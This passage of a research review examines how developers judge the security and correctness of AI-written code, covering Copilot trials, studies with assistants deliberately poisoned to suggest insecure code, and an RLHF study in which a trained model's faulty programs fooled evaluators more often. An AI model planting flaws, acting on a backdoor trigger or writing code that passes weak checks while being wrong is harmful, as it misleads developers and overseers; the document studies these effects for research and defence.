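When they used Copilot, 70% of the developers wrongly believed their code was secure, but the same people were wrong just as often without it. On the connection task, fewer of them were overconfident with Copilot than without. Had the researchers studied only Copilot use, they could easily have blamed Copilot for the overconfidence. To show that an assistant causes overconfidence, researchers need to find more of it with the assistant than without, as the Stanford team did for people with insecure answers.

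Copilot may still have had some influence on the ratings. Three participants with Copilot recognised that their solution was insecure, compared with eight without it. However, Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on the ratings. Five of the eight were also doing the Gmail task, where 12 of the 22 programs written without Copilot did not fully work, so some may have disagreed that they had solved the task securely because they had not finished it. But at least four people on that task agreed that they had solved it securely although their program did not fully work.

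Copilot may have increased the damage misplaced confidence can do, even if it made nobody more confident. It doubled the number of usable Gmail programs, and all 20 of them were insecure.

### Asking Copilot for a security review

Although participants knew that the researchers would judge security, only seven mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Five of them had pasted in a sentence from the task description that included the word "securely". The other two, C9 and D6, raised the subject deliberately. Both had rated their familiarity with the security protocol in their task as high or very high.

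C9 got the Gmail program working and then asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot gave several recommendations, including secure storage for credentials. C9 handed in the program without acting on them.

D6 began the connection task by telling Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's first answer still contained all three connection mistakes, including code that accepted any certificate, with a remark that this part needed replacing before real use. When D6 asked it to double-check the code for security, Copilot restored the certificate check, but the program remained insecure, like all the others.

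To see whether such a request would have helped other participants, the researchers added a final message to each of the 38 Copilot conversations that were still available: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". They chose this wording over D6's because it produced more thorough advice when they tried both on one faulty program.

On the connection task, Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and repaired the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases, and in 45% of the rest it recommended the check without writing it. These percentages fit 19 programs, of which eight received the fix, five received only advice and six received neither. At least 11 of the 19 would still have been insecure if the developers had accepted every change.

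The request helped much less with the Gmail programs. Copilot recommended protecting the application's secret key, but could not undo the developer's decision to store it in the code or in a local file. It suggested protecting stored access tokens with hidden files or restricted permissions, which the researchers consider inadequate because an attacker who controls the computer can bypass them. It did not mention the state value, PKCE or the missing authentication of Google's server.

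GPT-4o could repair some of the flaws that it had written or left in place, but usually did so only when asked. Asking would have taken one sentence, yet almost no developers did it. The replay shows what Copilot would have offered, but not whether developers would have used it; C9 received good advice and ignored it. The researchers also do not report whether the revised programs still worked. A developer who asked for a review and received a confident reply might have trusted the Gmail program more, even though it still had three serious flaws.

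### GitHub's trial with unit tests

GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran a larger trial in 2024 that measured functional correctness. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with Copilot or without AI. They wrote part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews. GitHub received 202 valid submissions, 104 written with Copilot and 98 without AI. It ran ten unit tests on each and reports that developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten (p < 0.01).

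That figure is a correction. GitHub's Japanese edition, *GitHub Copilotはコード品質を向上させるか？* (Bauer, 2024), still gives the original result of 56% with a p-value of 0.04. GitHub says it removed an invalid submission and replaced a misleading chart, but it does not explain why a smaller effect in almost the same sample now has a smaller p-value.

The actual pass rates are also unclear. According to heise online's *AI assistants help developers to improve the quality of their code*, 60.8% of programs written with Copilot passed all ten tests, compared with 39.2% of those written without it. In groups of this size, those rates would give a p-value of about 0.002, far below the 0.04 first reported. They also add up to 100%, as they would if they were each group's share of the developers who passed. If so, the true pass rates could be much lower, since a 53.2% increase could mean a rise from 40% to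 61% or from 10% to 15%.

GitHub's main report does not say whether participants could see the tests. GitHub's *Quality is key* (2025) describes the developers as "tasked with creating APIs to pass a set of unit tests", which suggests that they knew about the tests and may have had them while they worked. The trial therefore can't count as a study with hidden tests. If participants could run the tests, the result shows only that Copilot helped them pass visible tests in the time they had.

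In a second stage, 25 developers whose code had passed all the tests reviewed the submissions without knowing who had used Copilot. They found an average of 4.63 "code errors" per program with Copilot and 5.35 without. GitHub defined errors as faults that make code harder to read, such as unclear names or overlong lines, and excluded any that stop a program from working. Reviewers were also 5% more likely to approve the Copilot code, although *Quality is key* puts the difference at over 10%. Neither stage included a security audit.

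Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* reports criticisms by Dan Cîmpianu, a software developer in Romania. He objected that the task was simple and repetitive, and that Copilot's training data probably covered it well. GitHub says that each of the 202 submissions had at least ten reviews. Cîmpianu noted that this should have produced at least 2,020 reviews, but GitHub counted only 1,293, or about six per submission. He thought the study looked like marketing, and admitted his own bias against AI hype. GitHub's commercial interest doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to want the pass counts for each group and the exact instructions. GitHub directs questions about its methods to a press address.

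GitHub also treats confidence as a benefit in itself. It cites earlier research in which 85% of developers felt more confident in their code with Copilot, and suggests that this confidence let them revise their work without fear of causing errors. The reported results do not compare any developer's confidence with the number of tests their code passed, so they do not show whether that confidence was justified.

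## An assistant altered to suggest insecure code

Two people who ask an ordinary assistant for the same function may get different code, one version secure and the other flawed. If only the first person hands in secure code, the difference may have nothing to do with how carefully either of them read it. Some researchers avoid this problem by altering the assistant to suggest a flaw they have chosen. They can then count how many people keep the flaw, repair it or reject the suggestion. The hidden key is also simpler, because an auditor knows which mistake to look for. Participants write their own program and don't know there is a flaw to find, unlike in studies that ask people to find bugs inserted into finished programs.

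*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this design to study poisoning, an attack in which someone tampers with a model's training material so that it suggests insecure code. The study examined whether developers would stop such code themselves.

### A survey on trust

The researchers first surveyed 238 people. About 90% were students, but 83% had been paid to program at some point, and 95% had used an AI coding tool. Half of those who used completion tools trusted the suggestions "often" or "always", compared with 12% of those who used tools that generate code from a description. However, four in five users of completion tools named IntelliSense, a popular editor's built-in autocomplete that mostly lists functions that exist, so their answers are weak evidence of how much people trust tools like Copilot.

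People judged both kinds of tool mainly by whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrust. The survey included two pieces of code, each with a vulnerability, and 20 people (8%) found both vulnerabilities.

### Thirty professionals and three tasks

For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies and paid them $12 each. The developers had ten years of programming experience on average. One group of ten had a completion tool, another had a tool that generated whole pieces of code from a request in English, and a control group had neither. All three groups could search the web. Both tools ran on CodeGen, a publicly available model that the researchers had altered to give insecure code for the study's tasks.

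The researchers did not reveal the purpose of the study or the alteration. They asked participants to imagine they were building a real application, and gave them three tasks in Python:

- **Encryption.** Participants had to store social security numbers securely. The altered tools suggested a fixed key written into the program, where anyone who reads the code can find it. They also suggested ECB, a weak encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks.
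- **Database query.** Participants had to fetch the students taking a given subject. The suggested code joined the subject's name into the SQL command, the same mistake as in the Stanford experiment.
- **Address lookup.** Participants had to run a system command that finds the internet address of a domain name. The suggested code would also run any further commands that an attacker added to the name.

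The table shows how many people in each group wrote insecure code and, in brackets, how many kept the planted flaw. One control participant did not complete the encryption task.

| | Generation tool | Completion tool | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
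| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The researchers report a highly significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005). Their test statistic can be reproduced only by treating the 118 results as if they came from 118 people, which makes the p-value too small. But comparing the number of mistakes per person still supports the main finding. Seven of the ten people with the generation tool made all four mistakes, compared with one in the control group. The p-value against the control group is about 0.003 for the generation tool and about 0.08 for the completion tool.

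The rates for single tasks are much less certain because they come from groups of ten. A result of 7 in 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

One program was wrongly counted as secure. A participant known as G7 tried to protect the address lookup by rejecting names that contained a vertical bar or a percent sign, and the researchers printed the function as an example of secure code. But the function still accepts a semicolon, which also separates commands. The correct count of insecure programs for the generation tool is therefore at least eight of ten.

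### Why the completion tool did less damage

Most people with the completion tool began by searching the web, because the tool needed existing code to complete. Five pasted what they found, and the tool made no suggestions for pasted code. Three others typed out code from a web page and often ignored the suggestions, since they already knew what they were going to write. Many of the people who avoided a planted flaw therefore had not examined and rejected it. The published results do not separate rejected flaws from flaws that never appeared, which researchers would need a log of every suggestion to do.

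The web happened to be a good source for two of the tasks. Four control participants found the same page on encryption, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. Eight avoided command injection by using a library function whose default setting is safe, without considering the dangerous option. For the SQL query, nine of the ten control participants introduced the flaw themselves. The text and the results table are inconsistent about who the tenth was. According to the text, it was a participant who made the query secure by accident while fixing errors.

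### What participants said about checking

People with the generation tool typically typed a short request, skimmed the answer and checked that the output looked right. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code they submitted. G6, who wrote the address lookup without the tool, said that starting with a suggestion would have kept her from considering other solutions. She had noticed this happening in the previous task.

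Errors and time pressure also led people to accept flaws they might otherwise have avoided. C8, a security specialist using the completion tool, had chosen a secure encryption mode. While he was fixing an unrelated error, the tool suggested ECB, an insecure mode, and he accepted it. G7 tried to make a random key from the current time, which an attacker might have guessed anyway, but ran into errors and settled for the fixed key.

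G10 refused the suggested code in two tasks because he doubted it would work. He said he would happily use such code if he knew the tool was reliable. His caution protected him from a security flaw, but it was a reaction to a weak model and might disappear with a model that rarely makes functional mistakes.

More recent users also report little checking for security. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed developers about tools that suggest a programmer's next edit. Of those surveyed, 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, but only 12.3% explicitly checked for them.

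Oh and colleagues asked participants how well they understood their code, but not how secure they thought it was. Their experiment therefore shows that people accepted insecure code, but it doesn't show whether they were overconfident about its security.

### Security specialists did no better overall

Twelve of the 30 developers worked mainly in security, four in each group. With the completion tool, the specialists made 3 of 16 security decisions correctly, compared with 13 of 24 for the other developers. With the generation tool, the specialists did better than the others, making 4 of 16 decisions correctly compared with 2 of 24. Each comparison includes only four specialists and six others, so neither is good evidence about the effect of expertise.

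The groups were also less distinct than their labels suggest. The "non-security" developers mostly built tools for analysing programs, which is related to security, while most of the specialists knew little about secure encryption. Several specialists knew about SQL injection but still wrote vulnerable queries. C8 said he was "so rushed to finish the solution" that he had no time for security.

In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated the encryption task and a similar system-command task with 61 undergraduates from a security class, who used an altered version of the same model. The exercises did not mention security. In the first task, 58 students submitted the planted flaw, and 60 did in the second. Two of the three who avoided it in the first task had asked for a secure mode. Only one student is known to have received a planted flaw and removed it, and this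 student did so in both tasks.

The researchers used automatic scanners to find the flaws and had no control group. The system-command flaw is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the command. Scanners can't easily detect this, so some of the 60 programs may be harmless.

About half the students (31) had said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI code, but 28 of them still submitted code with the flaw in the first task. The only three students who avoided it came from this half, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that distrust is a useful first step. But if distrust made no difference, all three would still come from this half about one time in eight.

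Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a stronger model, GPT-4o, in *Beware EviLLM*. Between November 2024 and May 2025, they tampered with the ChatGPT sessions of 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training. Seventeen submitted code containing both planted vulnerabilities, and no participant recognised the tampering. One noticed strange text and submitted clean code, but thought the text was left over from the previous participant.

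### Deception and debriefing

These experiments depend on deception, because participants who know the assistant has been altered will search for the flaw. Researchers therefore have a duty to tell participants afterwards, since a developer may otherwise reuse an insecure pattern that seemed to work well in the study. Oh and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had noticed the vulnerabilities and whether they knew about poisoning, but do not describe a formal debriefing.

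Park and colleagues sent each student a report that revealed the deception and explained the flaws in their code. Among the 21 students who answered the trust question both before and after, the number who distrusted the security of AI code rose from 10 to 15. The researchers used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.033; a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Some extra distrust is unsurprising, because the students had just learned that their assistant was rigged. Nobody tested whether the students wrote safer code afterwards.

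### Planted faults that are not about security

Participants detected faults much more often in an experiment with functional faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests missed, and the researchers had warned participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

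In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people's checks got:

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
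| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who read and edited the code directly. Most of the failures happened because people checked the wrong thing, and in five cases the fault was visible in the output but they did not recognise it. Participants were clearly overconfident in 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

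The success rate ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, although the researchers had not noticed this difference in their pilot. An average detection rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers plant.

Planted faults may also differ from the ones that models make on their own. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a beginners' C course who used GPT-4o-mini. Whenever the model wrote a correct program, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug. The students knew to expect mistakes and saw failing tests, so the study measures how well they fixed bugs rather than whether they noticed them. When students responded to the first faulty program by editing it, they succeeded in 92% of cases with planted bugs and 63% with the model's own. The median edit was 4 characters for planted bugs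 and 24 for the model's own.

Pădurean and colleagues caution that this is not a fair comparison of difficulty, because planted bugs appeared only after the model had solved the problem. For the same reason, planted bugs can be unrepresentative. They are usually confined to one line of an otherwise correct program, while a natural fault may come from a misunderstood request and affect the whole program.

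### From acceptance to harm

The acceptance rates measure how well people catch a flaw when the assistant has been altered to suggest it. To estimate the harm from an ordinary assistant, we also need to know how often it suggests the flaw and how often people would write it without help. Suppose an assistant suggests a flaw with probability *q*, people keep it with probability *a*, and everyone who gets a sound suggestion hands in sound code. The share of submissions that are insecure is then *qa*, and the assistant does harm only if *qa* is greater than *c*, the insecure share without an assistant.

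For the encryption mode, Oh and colleagues found that 80% of people with the generation tool kept the planted flaw, while 11% of the control group made the same mistake. At that rate, an assistant would have to suggest the weak mode more than about 14% of the time (0.11/0.80) for its users to choose it more often than the control group did. If it suggested the weak mode 5% of the time, 4% of its users would choose it, fewer than in the control group, even though they would still accept 80% of the weak suggestions.

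For the SQL query, *a* and *c* were both 90%. Even an assistant that always suggested the flaw would not increase the number of insecure programs, and one that suggested it half the time would halve it. In the experiment with hired developers, Gemini also seems to have reduced insecure password storage.

These figures are rough because they come from groups of nine or ten, and *a* might change if flaws became rarer. In the agent experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it may mean that people check less when an assistant is usually right. This would matter little for the encryption mode, where the threshold would fall only from 14% to 11% even if everyone kept the flaw.

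The harm therefore depends mostly on *q*, which the researchers set close to 100%. A fourth group using the unaltered CodeGen would have shown how often the original model suggested these flaws and how much of the harm came from the alteration.

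## Judging finished programs against unseen tests

A participant who hands in faulty code may have written a poor request, missed an error in the assistant's answer or added one while editing. Some experiments test only participants' judgement, by giving them a problem description and a finished program and asking whether the program is correct. The experimenters check the answers against a test suite that participants never see.

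A person can judge several programs in the time it takes to write one, and researchers can choose how many of the programs are faulty. Researchers can also mix programs from two models without telling the judges which model wrote each one. If the judges make more mistakes with one model's programs, the difference must come from the programs themselves, because the judges didn't prompt the models or edit the code.

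Judging finished programs differs from ordinary programming work. A programmer who wrote the request and the surrounding code knows what the new code is for, and may be more eager than a stranger to see it work or less willing to find fault with it. Judges expect errors because their job is to find them. They only have to accept or reject a program, while a programmer who suspects a fault has to find and repair it. Judges may therefore reject a larger share of faulty programs than programmers would fix.

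### Ten students and 250 problems

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used judgments of finished programs to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. The worry is that people can reward only what looks right to them, so a faulty program that looks right is rated as highly as a correct one.

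The problems came from APPS, a public collection of programming puzzles. In one, the task is to find the cheapest set of books that would teach a reader several algorithms to a given level. Each puzzle has a reference solution and an average of 34 unit tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 20 students who already knew Python, most of them studying computer science or electronic engineering. Each student judged ten practice programs, after which the researchers kept ten students. They dropped those who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers and those who made careless mistakes, such as rejecting a program after giving it input in the wrong format. The remaining students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They could not copy the code out of the window, which made it harder to ask another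 model.

Evaluators rated their confidence that a program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an undecided evaluator counted as rejecting the program. The payments discouraged indecision. A right verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at partial confidence, a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea could therefore expect $5 from guessing at full confidence but only $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. The payments may also have raised the false approval rate for every model, since some evaluators who would otherwise have said "unsure" probably guessed "correct".

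### More approval without more correct programs

The researchers taught DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate the reference solutions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a second model to provide the reward, so they used tests instead of human ratings. Because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for that problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

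This reward resembled human judgement fairly well. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators, while the full test suite correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. Still, the programming part of the study tested simulated human feedback, which the paper's title does not make clear.

After the training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the share of correct programs barely rose. It had been about 35% at the start, according to a check of the published model by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The other results were:

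| | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4. Approving more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, so if the share of correct programs hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to faulty ones. The evaluators had therefore not simply become more lenient, because they would then have approved more correct programs too.

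They hadn't become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests and more varied ones. The false approval rates cover only problems that both models got wrong, roughly 100 of the 250, so the comparison doesn't depend on one model failing at harder problems.

The study's main weakness is that it had only ten evaluators, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Error rates rose for nine of the ten, but a test across all ten gives a p-value of 0.049, barely below the usual 0.05 threshold.

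### How the faults got past the evaluators

In one puzzle, a list contains only the numbers 1 and −1, and the program has to decide whether rearranging the list can make a given stretch add up to zero. The starting model's program decided this in a short function called "check", which looked only at the two ends of the stretch, and evaluators could easily see the mistake. The trained model's program had no such function, only nested loops that were hard to follow, and it passed every test the evaluators wrote. But it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

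Wen and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in the trained model's faulty programs, which had fewer helper functions and more separate paths through the code. Evaluators who could not follow a program tested it instead, and the trained model was good at writing programs that passed their tests. Its programs also had fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

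In another case, a faulty program passed four tests written by an evaluator, who then declared it correct with full confidence. The program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. If the evaluator had drawn four tests at random from that suite, the program would have passed all four about once in 200 tries. The evaluator's tests must have been far easier than typical APPS tests, and more tests of the same kind would probably have added little. Larger or more awkward inputs would have been more likely to expose the fault.

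A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. One puzzle asks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. According to Wen and colleagues, evaluators easily saw that the starting model's program was wrong, because it would crash when it looked at the banknotes of the previous two customers and there were none. But in Python, position −1 in a list means the last item, so the program would not crash there but would read the wrong customer's note and continue. The program was still faulty, so a rejection counts as a success even if the evaluator's reason was mistaken.

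### Rewarding two tests and rewarding all of them

The numbers can arise without deception. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are sound and 60 faulty, and an evaluator approves whatever passes a few simple tests. At first, 18 of the faulty programs pass. The developers then reward the model for passing such tests, and it learns to avoid the faults they reveal but not the others, so 30 of the faulty programs now pass.

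| Per 100 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs | 40 | 40 |
| Approved programs | 58 | 70 |
| Wrong verdicts | 18 | 30 |
| False approval rate | 30% | 50% |

These figures are invented, but the changes are close to the measured ones. The evaluator works as before, but the check has become less informative because the model has already trained against something very similar.

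If this explanation is right, rewarding the model for passing all the tests should not have the same effect. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained the starting model again, rewarding it only for programs that passed every APPS test, and had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the two-test reward. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched more closely how often they were right.

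Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself make faulty programs more convincing. The comparison suggests that the cause is the gap between the reward and real correctness, although it used fewer problems than the main experiment. This doesn't give developers an easy remedy, because most requests come without a complete test suite, and a developer who has one can run it instead of relying on a person's judgment.

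### Whether "mislead" implies intent

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended", because the developers did not set out to produce a misleading model. The term leaves open whether the model itself had anything like an intention, and the experiment gives little reason to think it did. To earn the reward, the model only had to write programs that passed two tests, which did not require it to represent an evaluator or what an evaluator might believe. "Mislead" is best read here as a description of what happened to the evaluators.

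Earlier researchers trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared, and could detect those programs almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, but it did little better than chance. The model may have had no internal record that its program was wrong, or the detector may have measured the wrong thing. In either case, a defence that works against deliberately planted faults may fail against faults that arise from ordinary training.

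Chandna and colleagues dispute that the training was ordinary. While trying to build on the study, they found that its software cut off long inputs. This did the most damage in a separate part of the study, where the model answered questions about stories. In 86–88% of cases, too little of the story remained for the model to work out the answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward.

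The case against the programming result is weaker. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit and lost their endings. The model's programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect in programming.

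The comparison with the all-tests reward supports that concession. If the second training run used the same length limits, it gave the model the same incentive to write dense code, yet the resulting faulty programs misled people far less often. Short limits may have increased the effect, but they probably didn't cause it alone.

The forum version also contains a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting inputs is common in popular training software and that a company with less computing power than the leading laboratories may well do the same. They stand by the word "unintended" but grant that "intentionality is a spectrum". This dispute matters less for the question of trust than for the theory of training, because evaluators accepted nearly half of the faulty programs whether the developers had made a mistake or a deliberate choice.

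That rate depends on who judged the programs and for how long, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary either. They suggest studying the effect of evaluators' ability in future work. Evaluators spent an average of nine minutes per program, close to the ten-minute limit, so many probably ran out of time. Experienced competitive programmers might also have known which awkward inputs to try. The 47.9% comes from students judging a small 2024 model's programs under time pressure.

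### Fifty minutes and a model's critique

Reviewers with far more time also miss a good deal. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors review Python code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. They wrote a critique of each program rather than accepting or rejecting it, and the hidden answer key was a bug that the researchers already knew about.

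The bugs were either inserted or natural. For the inserted bugs, contractors added a subtle fault to ChatGPT's programs and described it as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to check that a model acting as a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a person had noticed while rating its answers.

Neither set of bugs is typical of those a programmer meets. The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones, and harder to find because the contractors had designed them to be subtle. The natural set contained only bugs that the original rater had already caught, which made them easier to find, so it can't show how often people overlook ChatGPT's faults in general.

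McAleese and colleagues also trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques. Some contractors wrote critiques alone, and others started with one from CriticGPT, which they could change. Contractors then compared critiques of the same program without knowing where each had come from.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons. They preferred critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help to those that contractors wrote alone in 60.4%. The published error margins are narrow because they are calculated at only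 69% confidence. At the usual 95%, the ranges would be about 58–67% and 56–65%, both still clearly above 50%.

These are preferences between critiques, not detection rates. A rater may prefer a critique because it found the bug, is clearer, or covers more points. The thoroughness ratings are more informative, and contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more thorough critiques than contractors alone.

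However, both models reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, CriticGPT less often than ChatGPT. Contractors using CriticGPT raised fewer of these false alarms than the model alone but more than unaided people. They often deleted some of the model's comments and seldom added their own, so their critiques were more accurate than CriticGPT's but no more thorough.

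A critic that lists more problems will find more real ones but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off in CriticGPT by having it write several critiques and favouring longer or shorter ones. They did not know which setting would help people most.

One of their examples is the "/safedir" task from the Stanford experiment. ChatGPT's function worked out the full path, which deals with the two dots, and then checked whether the path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly identified that symbolic links and similarly named folders would get past this check, and recommended comparing whole folder names instead. That change would fix only the problem with similar names, and the function would still follow links out of the folder. CriticGPT also listed as a flaw that the function opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything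 else.

### When a test suite settled the matter

McAleese and colleagues assumed that people who catch more problems also make better judgements. They tested this directly in one set of experiments, using competition-style programming puzzles. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the test suite and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. They could not run the code. Some also received a model's critique of each solution.

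The critiques made no significant difference. They came from an early critic that lacked the later method of choosing among several critiques. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for it. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault in each solution. A critic that reports faults in both solutions also gives the reader little help in choosing between them.

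Critiques made written reviews more thorough, but they did not clearly improve reviewers' verdicts in the experiment that checked those verdicts against hidden tests. The contractors in that experiment could not run the programs, which is how Wen's students did much of their checking, so the result may understate what a reviewer could do with a critique and a few well-chosen tests.

In a separate trial, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, they asked someone to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only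 answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. CriticGPT may have helped by selecting answers that needed a second look, by explaining what was wrong with them, or both.

CriticGPT is now an old system, and its creators tested it mostly on short pieces of code. A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog says it was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer in that post can examine a whole code repository and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5. A reviewer that can run code could supply the demanding tests that Wen's students did not write. However, the comparison measures the quality of the models' comments, not how well people decide after reading them.

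## Experiments with tools that help programmers check AI code

Checking code takes time, and a check is not always worth it. Suppose an assistant's function has a 20% chance of being faulty, a particular test would expose half of such faults, and a missed fault would cost an hour later. Running the test saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so it pays only if it takes less time than that. In general, a check is worthwhile when

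*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* the chance of a fault, *d* the chance that the check reveals it, and *L* the loss from missing it. If a better assistant lowers *p* to 2%, the same test is worth only 36 seconds.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. If programmers behave the same way, making checks easier should reduce the amount of faulty code they accept. Several teams have built tools for this and scored the resulting code or verdicts. Their trials had only 15 to 30 participants each and used models that are now old.

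### Showing values beside the code

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested live programming, where the editor shows the value of each variable beside the line that sets it and updates the values as the user types. Without it, a programmer has to choose which values to print, add the print commands, run the code and match the output to the lines, then repeat these steps for the next suggestion.

Ferdowsi and colleagues gave live values to eight participants and an ordinary Run button to nine. The assistant used an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. Everyone did two fixed tasks, with ten minutes for each. Each fixed task came with five suggestions, which were the same for every participant. One was the letter-pair task described earlier, for which none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs using Pandas, a Python library, and two of its suggestions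 were correct. Participants also did one open task, either rewriting text by a set of rules or drawing a chart, for which they wrote their own requests. The researchers compared participants' beliefs about correctness with actual correctness only on the fixed tasks.

| | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs: submitted faulty code without noticing (over-reliance) | 0 | 3 |
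| Dog table: ran out of time while still checking (under-reliance) | 0 | 3 |
| Letter pairs: median share of time with the suggestions in front | 25% | 37% |
| Dog table: median share of time with the suggestions in front | 14% | 30% |

A difference of 0 in 8 against 3 in 9 could easily be chance (p = 0.206 for each task). One person failed in both ways, so five of the nine people with the Run button failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with live values. The p-value for that comparison is about 0.03, but it is only suggestive because the comparison mixes two kinds of failure and the researchers did not plan it. They also counted people as successful if they correctly identified what was wrong with the code but ran out of time to fix it. Everyone with live values therefore judged the suggestions correctly, but some may not have handed in correct code.

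Five of the eight people with live values found the letter-pair fault by looking at intermediate values, which showed two pairs with the same count. Only one person with the Run button found it that way. Another person, who missed the fault, chose a suggestion partly because of its comments. According to its opening comment, the code settled ties alphabetically, but it did not.

Participants with live values found the dog-table task less demanding and less frustrating. Live values did not reduce the reported workload on the letter-pair task, and participants who had them felt slightly less successful. Ferdowsi and colleagues explain that some of these participants ran out of time while fixing a fault they knew about, whereas three people without live values submitted code with the fault and felt finished. Participants with live values were also less confident that their letter-pair code was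 correct on inputs they had not seen. Their typical answer was "neutral", compared with "agree" in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

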